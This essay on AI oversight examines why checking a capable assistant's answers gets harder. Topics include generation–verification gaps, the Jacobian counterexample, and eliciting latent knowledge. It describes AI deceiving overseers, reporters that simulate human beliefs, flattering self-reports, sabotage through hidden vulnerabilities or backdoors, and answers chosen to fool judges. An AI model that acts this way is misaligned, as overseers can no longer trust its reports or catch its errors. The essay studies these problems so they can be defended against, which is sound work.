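How reliably a checker must catch false answers depends on how much harm a single missed one could do. Suppose a checker has a 20% chance of catching each false answer, independently of the others. An assistant that gives 20 false answers has only about a 1% chance of escaping detection (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). The checker therefore protects well against repeated cheating if the overseer can dismiss the assistant once it is caught. But the first false answer gets through 80% of the time, so the same checker is nearly useless if one false answer can do irreversible harm.

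Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about the evidence. Wentworth pointed out that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are very hard to recognise, so the lack of known examples shows little. Christiano suggested looking at fields where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who claims that a program is vulnerable can prove it by attacking the program, even if nobody can follow their reasoning.

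In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argued that most goods in an ordinary house are worse than they need to be in ways that buyers do not notice. He expected alignment research delegated to AI to have the same defect. One reply objected that this confuses "verification is easier than generation" with "verification is easy", so hidden flaws in a refrigerator matter only if building a better one would be easier than noticing them. The objection is fair for buying refrigerators but applies less well to overseeing an assistant, because a flaw that the overseer misses can do harm whether or not they could have done the work themselves.

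### Why more acceptable answers do not make checking easier

The pile of sand was easy to make because so many piles would have been tall enough. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain why having many acceptable answers helps the producer more than the checker. Suppose someone generates candidate answers at random and checks each until one passes. If one candidate in a million is acceptable, this takes a million checks on average. If 100,000 in a million are acceptable, it takes ten. Each check takes the same effort in both cases, so the gap between producing an answer and checking it shrinks from a factor of a million to a factor of ten only because producing has become easier.

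Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts. A larger board is easier to hit, but it may be no easier to say exactly where its edge is. The producer can aim for the middle, while the checker has to judge the dart wherever it lands. For example, a doctor can write a safe treatment plan by keeping to familiar drugs and doses, but a colleague checking an unfamiliar plan has to judge whatever it contains.

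How hard it is to check an answer depends on how complicated the boundary is between right and wrong answers. Having more acceptable answers does not always make checking harder. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and the last digit shows whether a given number is odd.

People sometimes simplify that boundary deliberately. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's example noted that most websites do not let users enter HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. They offer a simpler formatting language instead, which excludes plenty of harmless HTML but means the site no longer has to tell it apart from the harmful kind.

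When a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two, so checking is no harder than producing. This is little help to an overseer who needs the assistant because they cannot produce the answer themselves.

### Facts, computations and matters of taste

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation–verification gap in language models. The *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it, as when someone cannot remember a name but can pick it from a list. The *computational* gap concerns problems like those in NP, where finding a solution takes more work than testing one. The *aesthetic* gap is the difference between recognising good work and creating it; for example, many people can tell that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant, but few can write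 like it.

The factual gap, between recognising an answer and recalling it, depends on having met the fact before. Participants who had never heard of Lewin's leadership experiment had little basis for recognising the right answer, let alone recalling it. A computational gap is more useful to an overseer who doesn't know the answer, because they can still test the one they are given. The aesthetic gap lets people judge work they could not produce, though no objective measure shows whether their judgement is right.

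Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap by training models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. Models from all four families they tested learned to judge proposed answers before they could supply them. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to supply the answers but remained better at judging them.

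The researchers then rewrote the facts so that each had a new answer. The models gave the new answer to open questions but confirmed both the new answer and the old one when asked to judge them. An overseer could run into this weakness in chat. If a model has learned both an outdated treatment and its replacement, it may confirm whichever one the user asks about.

A gap can also exist when a model is only modestly good at judging its own work. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a model write several short stories and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. The paper counts a gap if, for some number of attempts, the chosen output is better on average than a single attempt. With GPT-5.2 judging quality, choosing between even two stories helped. The benefit grew with more stories and was greater for the larger of the two models tested.

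For answers that are simply right or wrong, suppose that each attempt is right with probability p. The model makes two attempts, and when exactly one is right, it picks that one with probability q. Choosing then raises its accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2q − 1),

which is positive whenever q is above one half. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. The model has a gap by this definition, although it picks the wrong answer in 40% of the cases where the choice matters. That may be enough to improve it through training, but an overseer could not rely on it to say whether a particular answer is right.

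Some tests show little difference between checking answers and producing them. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen models were about equally accurate at both, on difficult mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Smaller models were worse at checking. The standard for checking was strict. A model saw the options one at a time and passed a question only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of the questions if its errors were independent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The models did much better when they saw all the options together and had to choose one, but an overseer who receives a single answer has no other options to compare it with.

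### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

In July 2026 an AI model helped produce a long-sought answer to the Jacobian conjecture, and people could check it almost at once. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For a map with three inputs and three outputs, nine partial derivatives describe how fast each output changes with each input. Their determinant, the *Jacobian*, is the factor by which the map scales small volumes, and its sign shows whether the map preserves or flips orientation. If the Jacobian is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed in a small enough region around that point. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

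Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) states the map that refutes this. With inputs x, y and z, its outputs are

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A checker has to establish two things. One is that different inputs give the same output, so that no map can reverse this one. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0), since every term except z in the first line vanishes. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

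u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The output is again (−1/4, 0, 0). Tao lists a third input that gives the same result, but two are enough.

The checker also has to show that the Jacobian is constant. The direct way is to work out the nine derivatives, expand the determinant and see that everything cancels except −2. This is tedious by hand and very quick for a computer algebra program. A substitution makes it short enough for paper. Where x is not zero, let r = 1/x and s = y + 1/x. The first two outputs become

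u = s² + rs − ws³

v = 4s + 2r − 3ws².

The Jacobian of (u, v, w) with respect to (s, r, w) is 2(2s + r − 3ws²) − s(4 − 6ws), which simplifies to 2r, or 2/x. The Jacobian of (s, r, w) with respect to (x, y, z) is −x. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the original map is the product of these two, which is −2 wherever x is not zero. Because the Jacobian of the original map is a polynomial, it must then equal −2 everywhere.

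Finding the map was far harder than checking it. Tao notes that the Jacobian of such a map could have terms up to degree 18, which gives roughly 1,300 coefficients that must all be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao therefore thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find an example. Levent Alpöge announced this counterexample on 20 July and credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day.

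This is the most favourable case for a person checking a model's work. The checker does not need to know how Fable found the map, or whether it was trying to help, because the calculation would expose a false example from any source. They do need to know some calculus and what the conjecture says. Someone without that background could confirm the arithmetic for the two inputs but would have to trust a program or another person for the rest.

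The check also takes little work because one example is enough to refute a claim about all maps. The case with two inputs and two outputs is still open, according to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026), and mathematicians have verified the conjecture there only for maps of degree up to 100. If a model's answer were that the conjecture holds in this case, no pair of inputs could confirm it. The overseer would have to check a proof that covers every such map.

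## Claims an overseer cannot check

Whether a person can check a claim depends on what they know, as with the Jacobian counterexample, but also on their resources and deadline. An *unverifiable claim* is one that a particular overseer cannot test well enough to rely on before their deadline, using the money, working hours and tools they have and any training they could get in time. Such a claim may still be true, and obvious to somebody else.

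Philosophers have studied the same difficulty with human experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how laypeople can judge between rival experts when limits of time, cost or ability keep them from becoming experts before they must decide. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* relative to a person's position if someone in that position cannot tell whether it is true. The claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, who could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in the street there on the day will be able to see for themselves.

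Better tools can also make a claim checkable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle first confirmed it by telescope in September 1846.

### Who could check, and when

Economists divide goods by when buyers can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a good that people can inspect before they buy, and wine as one they can judge only afterwards. Buyers of *credence goods*, such as car repairs and medical treatment, may never learn whether they needed what they got. A driver whose car runs again can't tell whether the mechanic replaced more parts than necessary.

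The remedy depends on why the overseer cannot check an assistant's claim. If only an expert can check it, the overseer can pay for a second opinion on that claim or on a random sample of claims. If it can be checked only after the decision, the overseer can choose an option that is easy to reverse and record whether the claim was right, for use in later decisions. Neither remedy helps with a claim that nobody can ever check, such as one about a private conversation that left no trace.

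Seeing what an assistant did may not be enough to oversee it. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 participants, in which sellers knew what buyers needed and buyers did not. In theory, either of two rules should have made the market efficient. Requiring sellers to provide a treatment good enough to solve the buyer's problem made a large difference. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received, but not whether they had needed it, had a minor effect at best. The parallel is loose because these were people trading for money, but an overseer who reads a complete log of an assistant's actions is in much the same position as the buyers who could verify their treatment.

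### Kinds of unverifiable claim

Some claims rest on specialist knowledge that the overseer cannot look up. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that sends its operator all the data from its camera and its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The operator has the same data as the drone's AI system but can't interpret the LiDAR points, so they can't use those points to check what the system reports about an object's shape or distance. The report may be easy to understand, but an assistant that puts a technical claim into plain words doesn't necessarily help a layperson tell whether it is true.

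An overseer can't check a forecast until the outcome is known. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) points out that researchers can't yet translate an empirical claim such as "this drug target is promising" into a form that a proof checker could check. Years of trials might settle the claim, but a company has to decide whether to pay for those trials before it has the results. Counterfactual claims can be even harder to check. Once a patient has taken a drug and recovered, nobody can observe whether that patient would have recovered without it. A trial can estimate how much the drug helps on average, but not whether it helped that patient.

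Confirming that something is absent, such as a security flaw in a piece of code, can require ruling out every possibility. Suppose a saboteur would exploit one of 100 possible vulnerabilities, and a reviewer has time to check three at random. If there is sabotage, the reviewer has a 3% chance of finding it. A reviewer who initially thought sabotage was 50% likely should still think it about 49% likely after finding nothing.

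A claim of novelty is also a claim of absence: that nobody has published the result before. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research in *Autonomous Research Agents*. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with any account of how the novelty of results was checked. The same share came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small, and some of these judgements depended on who was classifying the system. Still, some claims are unverifiable only because nobody kept the evidence, which developers could fix with little effort.

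More resources for checking may not resolve disagreements about interpretation or quality. If an assistant says that a story is about forgiveness, an overseer can read the whole story and still disagree with another careful reader about whether that is right. People can check whether they enjoy a story, but they are not the authority on whether a historian would find it accurate.

A model's reports about itself are hard to check because there is often nothing else to compare them with. Behaviour is an exception, since researchers can ask a model how it would act and then measure what it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this with 12 model configurations on nine evaluations, covering traits such as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users who object to a correct answer. The models' predictions of which situations would make them misbehave more or less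 were almost unrelated to what they did (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is perfect). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched a model's behaviour just as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better (0.35).

The models' self-descriptions were mostly a general theory of how AI assistants behave. They also tended to be flattering, understating harmful behaviour more when the question was about the model itself than when it was about a generic agent. The newest models in the study did not clearly do better. A model may make poor predictions like these because it lacks the information, which is a different problem from having the information and not reporting it.

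### The vault and its camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery and sensors. Its predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate such predicted videos, and the system looks for plans whose predicted videos they would rate highly.

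Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the plans by the video. The video looks good if the diamond stays safe, but also if a thief takes it and the camera goes on showing a fake image of it. To predict that fake image, however, the predictor must in some form represent the fact that someone tampered with the camera. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting the system to report this fact, which the overseers want to know. Friedl and colleagues add that "latent" here means hidden from whoever is asking.

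Developers could train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

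| Situation | Is the diamond there? | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft in full view | No | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a faked image | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Developers can label only the situations that people judge correctly, which are the top two rows. Both reporters give the same answers there, so the honest one scores no higher than the simulator. If people make predictable mistakes when they label, the simulator scores higher. Suppose people fall for the same trick on 20 of 1,000 questions and label them wrongly. A perfect simulator reproduces those mistakes and scores 100%, while a translator that is always right scores 98%.

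Asking more questions would not expose the simulator. If the overseer asks whether anyone has touched the camera, the simulator gives the answer a person would infer from the video, which the overseer could have worked out without asking.

Christiano and colleagues considered many remedies. In one, a person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person who is watching, then supplies the correct labels. A reporter that copies the watcher's beliefs would give wrong answers when the watcher was fooled. But a reporter could pass this training by simulating a more thorough person, one who considers every trick the operator might have thought of. It would still fail later if a theft relied on some fact about electronics that no human knows. They also considered favouring reporters that are simple or fast, on the theory that translating the predictor's internal state takes less work than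 simulating a person. For a very large predictor, translating might take more work.

Friedl and colleagues later proved a general version of the difficulty. Suppose a training method rewards answers the evaluator believes and does not distinguish between systems that do equally well in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, the method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern the system can learn, every fully capable system trained this way will simulate the evaluator.

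With a perfect evaluator, the theorem shows only that training *may* go wrong. Real training methods favour some systems over others that score equally well, and nobody knows which kind of reporter they would favour. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%. The proof also covers only methods that depend on a system's behaviour, so methods that examine a model's internal workings might still succeed. Some papers, including *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), treat the gap between what models represent and what they output as an observed fact. That paper cites work that found patterns related to truth in models' internal activity without using labelled examples.

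### Consistency across repeated questions

Overseers who can't test a claim directly can test something that tends to go along with its truth. The value of such an indirect check depends on how much more often true claims pass it than false ones do. By Bayes' rule,

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false).

If 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones pass a check, passing triples the odds that a claim is true. If true and false claims pass equally often, passing is no evidence that a claim is true, even if the check looks demanding.

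One such check is to ask the same question several times. This works when the assistant is guessing, because guesses vary. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that don't vary, where a model gave the same wrong answer in its default reply and in all 15 random samples. On trivia and science questions, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

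A hypothetical example shows how this weakens the check. Suppose a small model and a larger one answer the same 100 questions, and their right answers are always consistent. The small model gets 30 wrong, 20 inconsistently and 10 consistently, so asking again exposes two-thirds of its errors. The larger model gets 12 wrong, 2 inconsistently and 10 consistently, so asking again exposes only a sixth. A consistent answer triples the odds that the small model is right, but raises the odds for the larger model by only 20%.

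Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They scored it by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent ones. The low scores on consistent errors are almost guaranteed by definition, because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. More surprisingly, detectors trained on the models' internal activity also did worse on these errors, which suggests that examining a model's internal activity helps less when the model has learned the fact wrong.

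A different model can provide better evidence. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement counts as evidence only if, given that the first expert believes the claim, the second is more likely to agree when it is true than when it is false. A guru's followers agree with the guru either way, so their agreement adds nothing, however many of them there are. For the same reason, if two models learned a popular misconception from the same websites, their agreement would add little evidence.

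Checking for consistency is also a weak way to detect a human simulator. An overseer might catch a simulator by comparing two nearly identical break-ins, if it reports tampering only in the one where people could see the tampering. But Christiano and colleagues note that training against such comparisons rewards any reporter that looks consistent to people, and they suspect that a dishonest reporter could always manage that.

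### Sources

A source is good evidence if the overseer can open it, find the relevant passage and see that it supports the claim. Checking sources this way catches invented references, which Ding and colleagues list among the ways an automated research paper can go wrong. But it only shows that the document supports the claim, so the overseer still has to judge whether the document is right.

Citing real sources selectively can mislead. Suppose 20 research groups test a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by accident. The chance that at least one of them will is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). An assistant could then cite a genuine study that reports exactly the benefit it claims. To notice the problem, the overseer would have to know about the other 19 studies, so claiming that the cited study is representative is another claim of absence.

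The interests behind a source can be easier to check than its claims. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A layperson who can't follow the statistics can still see who paid for a report. Drug-company funding is a reason to trust a report less, but it doesn't show whether that report is wrong.

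### The record on questions with known answers

People can use an expert's track record to judge the expert even when they can't follow the reasoning. Goldman gives the example of someone who predicts eclipses. Laypeople can't assess the predictions when they are made, but anyone can later see whether the eclipses happen. If the person is repeatedly right, observers can infer that they have some special knowledge. An overseer can check an assistant's short-term forecasts in the same way, or mix test questions in with the real ones, using questions whose answers they have already paid an expert to find.

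An assistant's past accuracy is evidence about its answers to new questions only if those questions resemble the old ones in the features that cause its errors. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, and the overseer can check 800 of the answers. The assistant gets 99% of those 800 right, but only 60% of the other 200. Its measured accuracy is 99%, while its overall accuracy is about 91%, and 80 of its 88 errors are among the 200 answers the overseer can't check. Checking more of the 800 would make the 99% estimate more precise, but it would not reveal the lower accuracy on the other 200.

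There are ordinary reasons to expect an assistant's errors to concentrate on questions without known answers. These questions often lack known answers because they are hard, and developers have no reliable labels for correcting an assistant on them. A human simulator is the extreme case, since it answers correctly whenever people know the truth. Forecasts have a similar problem, because people can score an assistant's predictions about next month long before they can score its predictions for 2050.

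Expert spot checks avoid this if the overseer samples at random from the questions that matter, including the hardest. But they work only for claims that an expert could check with enough time and effort.

### Choosing answers by an imperfect check

An indirect check also becomes less reliable when people use it to choose among many answers. The highest-scoring answer may be the best one, or it may be the one whose score is most inflated. Reddy and Karmakar demonstrated this with small candidate programs that had to reproduce the output of a hidden program. They measured how good each candidate really was by running it, and they trained a simple judge to score candidates by their surface features, without running them.

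A candidate picked at random matched the hidden program on about 8% of the test inputs. Running 2,048 candidates and picking the best raised this to 83%. When the judge picked instead, the match rate rose up to about 512 candidates, then fell to 10% at 2,048, while the judge's scores kept rising. In a larger set of programs, the match rate levelled off instead of falling.

In a related experiment, language models judged code that other models had written. A model instructed to fool the judge failed to get inflated scores. But selecting from answers written without that instruction yielded some that the judge rated much too highly. An overseer who asks for many drafts and keeps the most convincing one can therefore end up with a misleading answer even if the assistant never tried to mislead them.

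## The argument against chat, premise by premise

The case against chat combines research on explanations, human oversight of algorithms, and how developers train models. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An assistant's advice improves oversight only as far as the overseer can tell its true claims from its false ones.
2. The checking cost rises with the capability gap.
3. Nothing in free chat forces that cost down, because each answer to a doubt is another claim to check.
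4. Training on the overseer's approval rewards whatever convinces the overseer.

Conclusion: past some gap, the overseer either defers to the assistant or ignores it, and neither is oversight.

All four premises can hold even if the assistant doesn't want to deceive anyone and only makes honest mistakes.

### Advice the overseer can judge

An explanation can make people more confident without helping them notice mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that a person and a model together outperform both the person alone and the model alone only if the model's explanation lets the person verify its recommendation. In one example, a model is asked whether a maze has a way out. If the model's answer is only "yes", people have to solve the maze themselves, trust the model blindly or disregard it. If the model also highlights the path, they can trace it and see whether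 it crosses a wall. This works less well when the answer is "no", because there is no path to highlight.

Fok and Weld then sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanations let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. One of these was the reading test by Bowman and colleagues, in which participants could search the text. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did no better than the more accurate of the two alone. In the remaining three it did, but showing the recommendation and the model's confidence without an explanation had the same effect. The pattern fits the premise well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

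People do benefit from advice they can't judge. A patient who follows a good doctor's instructions will usually do better than one who guesses. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Rohin Shah compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. Shah wants to hire the most competent people possible, even those more competent than Shah, because the work then tends to be better. Shah also lists the risk of hiring someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it, and considers such risks more severe with AI.

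This objection does not refute the premise, because the premise is about oversight. A patient who obeys a better doctor gets better treatment but is no more likely to notice the doctor's mistakes. Employers also have evidence from outside the conversation, such as references and past results, and the law may hold an employee responsible for fraud.

### A model of overriding

In the simple model introduced earlier, an overseer of two-option questions overrides the assistant's wrong answers at rate d and its right answers at rate f. The overseer improves on the assistant's accuracy, p, only if d/f exceeds p/(1 − p). For example, an overseer with d = 0.4 and f = 0.05 is eight times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. With an assistant that is right 75% of the time, they raise accuracy to 81.25%, but with one that is right 95% of the time, they lower it to 92.25%. In 1,000 questions,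 the better assistant makes 50 mistakes. The overseer corrects 20 of them but also overrides 47 or 48 of the 950 right answers. This overseer lowers accuracy whenever the assistant is right more than eight-ninths of the time.

A sensible overseer would override less often as the assistant improved. Suppose that each answer arouses some suspicion, that wrong answers arouse more on average, and that suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. The overseer overrides an answer when suspicion passes a threshold they choose. Raising the threshold lowers both d and f, but f falls by a larger proportion. The table compares an overseer who keeps d = 0.4 and f = 0.05 with one who is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones but always sets the threshold that maximises accuracy.

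| | Assistant right 75% | Assistant right 95% | Assistant right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio d/f needed to beat the assistant | 3 | 19 | 99 |
| Team accuracy with fixed d and f | 81.25% | 92.25% | 94.45% |
| Team accuracy with the best threshold | 81.4% | 95.2% | 99.0% |
| Wrong answers overridden with the best threshold | 46% | 8% | 0.5% |

The second overseer never falls behind the assistant, but only because they hardly ever intervene. At 99%, the policy that gives the highest accuracy lets through more than 99% of the assistant's mistakes. An overseer may therefore defer because deferring produces the most right answers, rather than out of laziness or gullibility.

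*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison with real decisions. It pools ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting misinformation, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and contradicted a person's first judgement, and people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. In another 13%, the AI was wrong and contradicted a correct first judgement, and people kept their answer 80% of the time. If people never abandoned an answer on which they and the AI already agreed, they overrode about 45% of the AI's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. The ratio of those rates is 2.5, below the roughly 3.3 needed to match the AI alone, and the rates imply a joint accuracy of about 74%. These are averages, and in some datasets people with advice did beat the AI.

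Other evidence suggests that overriding often does harm. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judging whether statements were deceptive scored 76% with advice from a model that scored 90% alone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make outcomes worse. But people can sometimes spot errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the software displayed a wrong one. This shows that d was greater than f, which is necessary for improving on the tool but may not be enough.

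The model leaves out how long checking takes. If an overseer spends 15 minutes on each answer and catches 40% of errors, they catch one error every two and a half hours with the 75% assistant and one every 62.5 hours with the 99% assistant. Few people would stay attentive for that long. The model also keeps d fixed as the assistant improves, although the mistakes that remain may be the ones the overseer is worst at noticing. And it counts every error equally, which can make oversight look less worthwhile than it is.

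### Whether accuracy is the right test

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does A units of harm and rejecting a right one does B. Overriding then reduces the total harm if

d/f > (p/(1 − p)) × (B/A).

If accepting a wrong answer is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold for an assistant that is right 95% of the time drops from 19 to 0.95, so the overseer who lowered accuracy to 92.25% is now well worth having.

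This supports an objection to judging overseers by whether they outperform the model. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that developers build many AI systems to make better decisions than human experts in at least some respect. If overseers had to improve such a system's average accuracy, most would fail from the start. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) instead has overseers monitor a system for signs of risk, for which they need the means to stop it or change what it does. Someone who halts a program that is about to delete medical records has done this well, even if they could not have written the program or decided which records to keep.

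Berger and colleagues' results show that the two standards can favor different procedures. They compared advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. Separate judgment was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall but nearly 12 points less accurate in cases where the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. Advice was therefore the better choice for anyone mainly concerned with catching the AI's errors.

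So the objection is right about accuracy, but overseers still need to tell good answers from bad. If they cannot do that at all, d equals f, and every extra rejection changes the expected harm by the same amount. The least harmful policy is then to accept everything or reject everything, depending on the stakes, and these are the two outcomes in the argument's conclusion. For example, if an assistant is right 95% of the time and its errors are 20 times as harmful as needless rejections, the overseer should reject everything, which makes consulting the assistant pointless.

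### How the gap raises the cost of checking

More capable assistants take on longer tasks and can use methods their overseers have never seen. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and Buhl (2026) warn that when AI agents do alignment research, some of their solutions may involve arguments people cannot evaluate. They also expect agents to make mistakes unlike those of human researchers. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to check the file name.

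In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verification depends on human time and experience. They argue that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code because users could check these in seconds. They predict that a growing range of work will be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and that firms will be tempted to use the unverified results anyway. Fewer people may also be able to check the work, since people learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, which AI is taking over. These claims come from an economic model, which gives reasons to expect the cost of verification to rise but doesn't measure the rise.

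Better models may also give better explanations, which would make checking easier. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, uses the example of prime numbers in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Statistical tests can show that a large number is almost certainly prime without searching for its factors. Someone told only that the number is prime has little basis for judging the claim, but could accept it after a model explained how the tests work. Explanations like this make a laborious check quick, as a change of variables did for the Jacobian counterexample.

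But they work only when there is an explanation the overseer can follow and test. Leike discusses a hypothetical system that predicts biological processes in detail but cannot explain its predictions to people. If it used them to design a drug, even people with an equally capable assistant would need human trials to tell whether the drug was safe, and those trials would miss side effects that take a very long time to appear.

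Some tasks stay easy to check however capable the assistant becomes. Wei notes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. They could not easily see whether it leaks passwords. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that alignment work cannot be delegated if survival depends on even one property that is hard to check. Survival does not depend on a photo-sharing site, so an overseer might accept the risk of a leak or pay for a security audit. The premise is therefore true of many tasks but not all, and it gives no reason to expect chat to fail where every property that matters is easy to check.

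### The break-even point

Checking a model's work reaches a *break-even point* when it takes as much effort as doing the work. Beyond that point, an overseer who could do the work has no reason to ask a model for it and then check the result.

The break-even point comes sooner if some answers fail the check. Let w be the effort it takes the overseer to do the work and v the effort it takes to check an answer, and suppose the assistant's answer passes with probability q. If it fails, the overseer does the work. Delegating therefore takes an average effort of v + (1 − q)w, which is less than w only if v < qw. So checking must take less effort than the work itself if every answer passes, and less than half as much if half of them pass.

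Leike gives an example that may be past the break-even point. Programmers normally learn a lot about code by running it, but they cannot safely run code that might attack their own systems. They have to find any hidden flaw by reading the code, and rewriting the program from scratch could be easier. They may also not know what to look for. A malicious model could plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who had never heard of this attack would see nothing wrong with the training code.

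The break-even point therefore depends on both the task and how far the overseer trusts the assistant. Suppose a program takes ten hours to write, two hours to review for ordinary bugs and 15 hours to review for deliberately hidden ones. An overseer who worries only about ordinary bugs should delegate the program, but one who suspects sabotage should write it themselves if they can. When the assistant is far more capable than the overseer, the overseer can't do the work themselves. If checking it also takes more time than they have, they must either trust the answer or do without it.

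### Why asking again may not help

When overseers in chat doubt an answer, they ask about it. Asking makes the answer easier to check if the reply leads to something they can test, such as a quotation they can search for, but often the reply doesn't. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug is safe with one they already take, and the assistant says yes. Asked why, it replies that different enzymes in the liver break down the two drugs. Asked whether one drug could still affect the other's enzyme, it replies that the effect is too small to matter at normal doses. Each reply is more precise than the last, but a layperson can't test any of them, so they now have three claims they can't check instead of one.

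In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes how a model can make checking take much less work. People miss many bugs when they review a large codebase, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can decide much more easily whether it is real. An overseer can ask for this help in a chat. If reading the whole codebase would take 40 hours and checking a suspected bug takes ten minutes, the overseer can check 20 suspected bugs in less than three and a half hours.

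The time saved depends on the assistant producing such a list. If it reports no bugs, or lists 20 trivial ones and leaves out a serious one, the overseer still needs 40 hours to find out whether it missed anything. So the objection shows that conversation can reduce the time checking takes, which is consistent with the premise. Free chat has no rule or incentive that makes the assistant expose the flaw that matters, and structured protocols are attempts to supply one.

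### What training on approval rewards

If developers reward a model when its overseer approves of an answer, a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a right one. Bowkis and Buhl argue that, as a result, the model's mistakes tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

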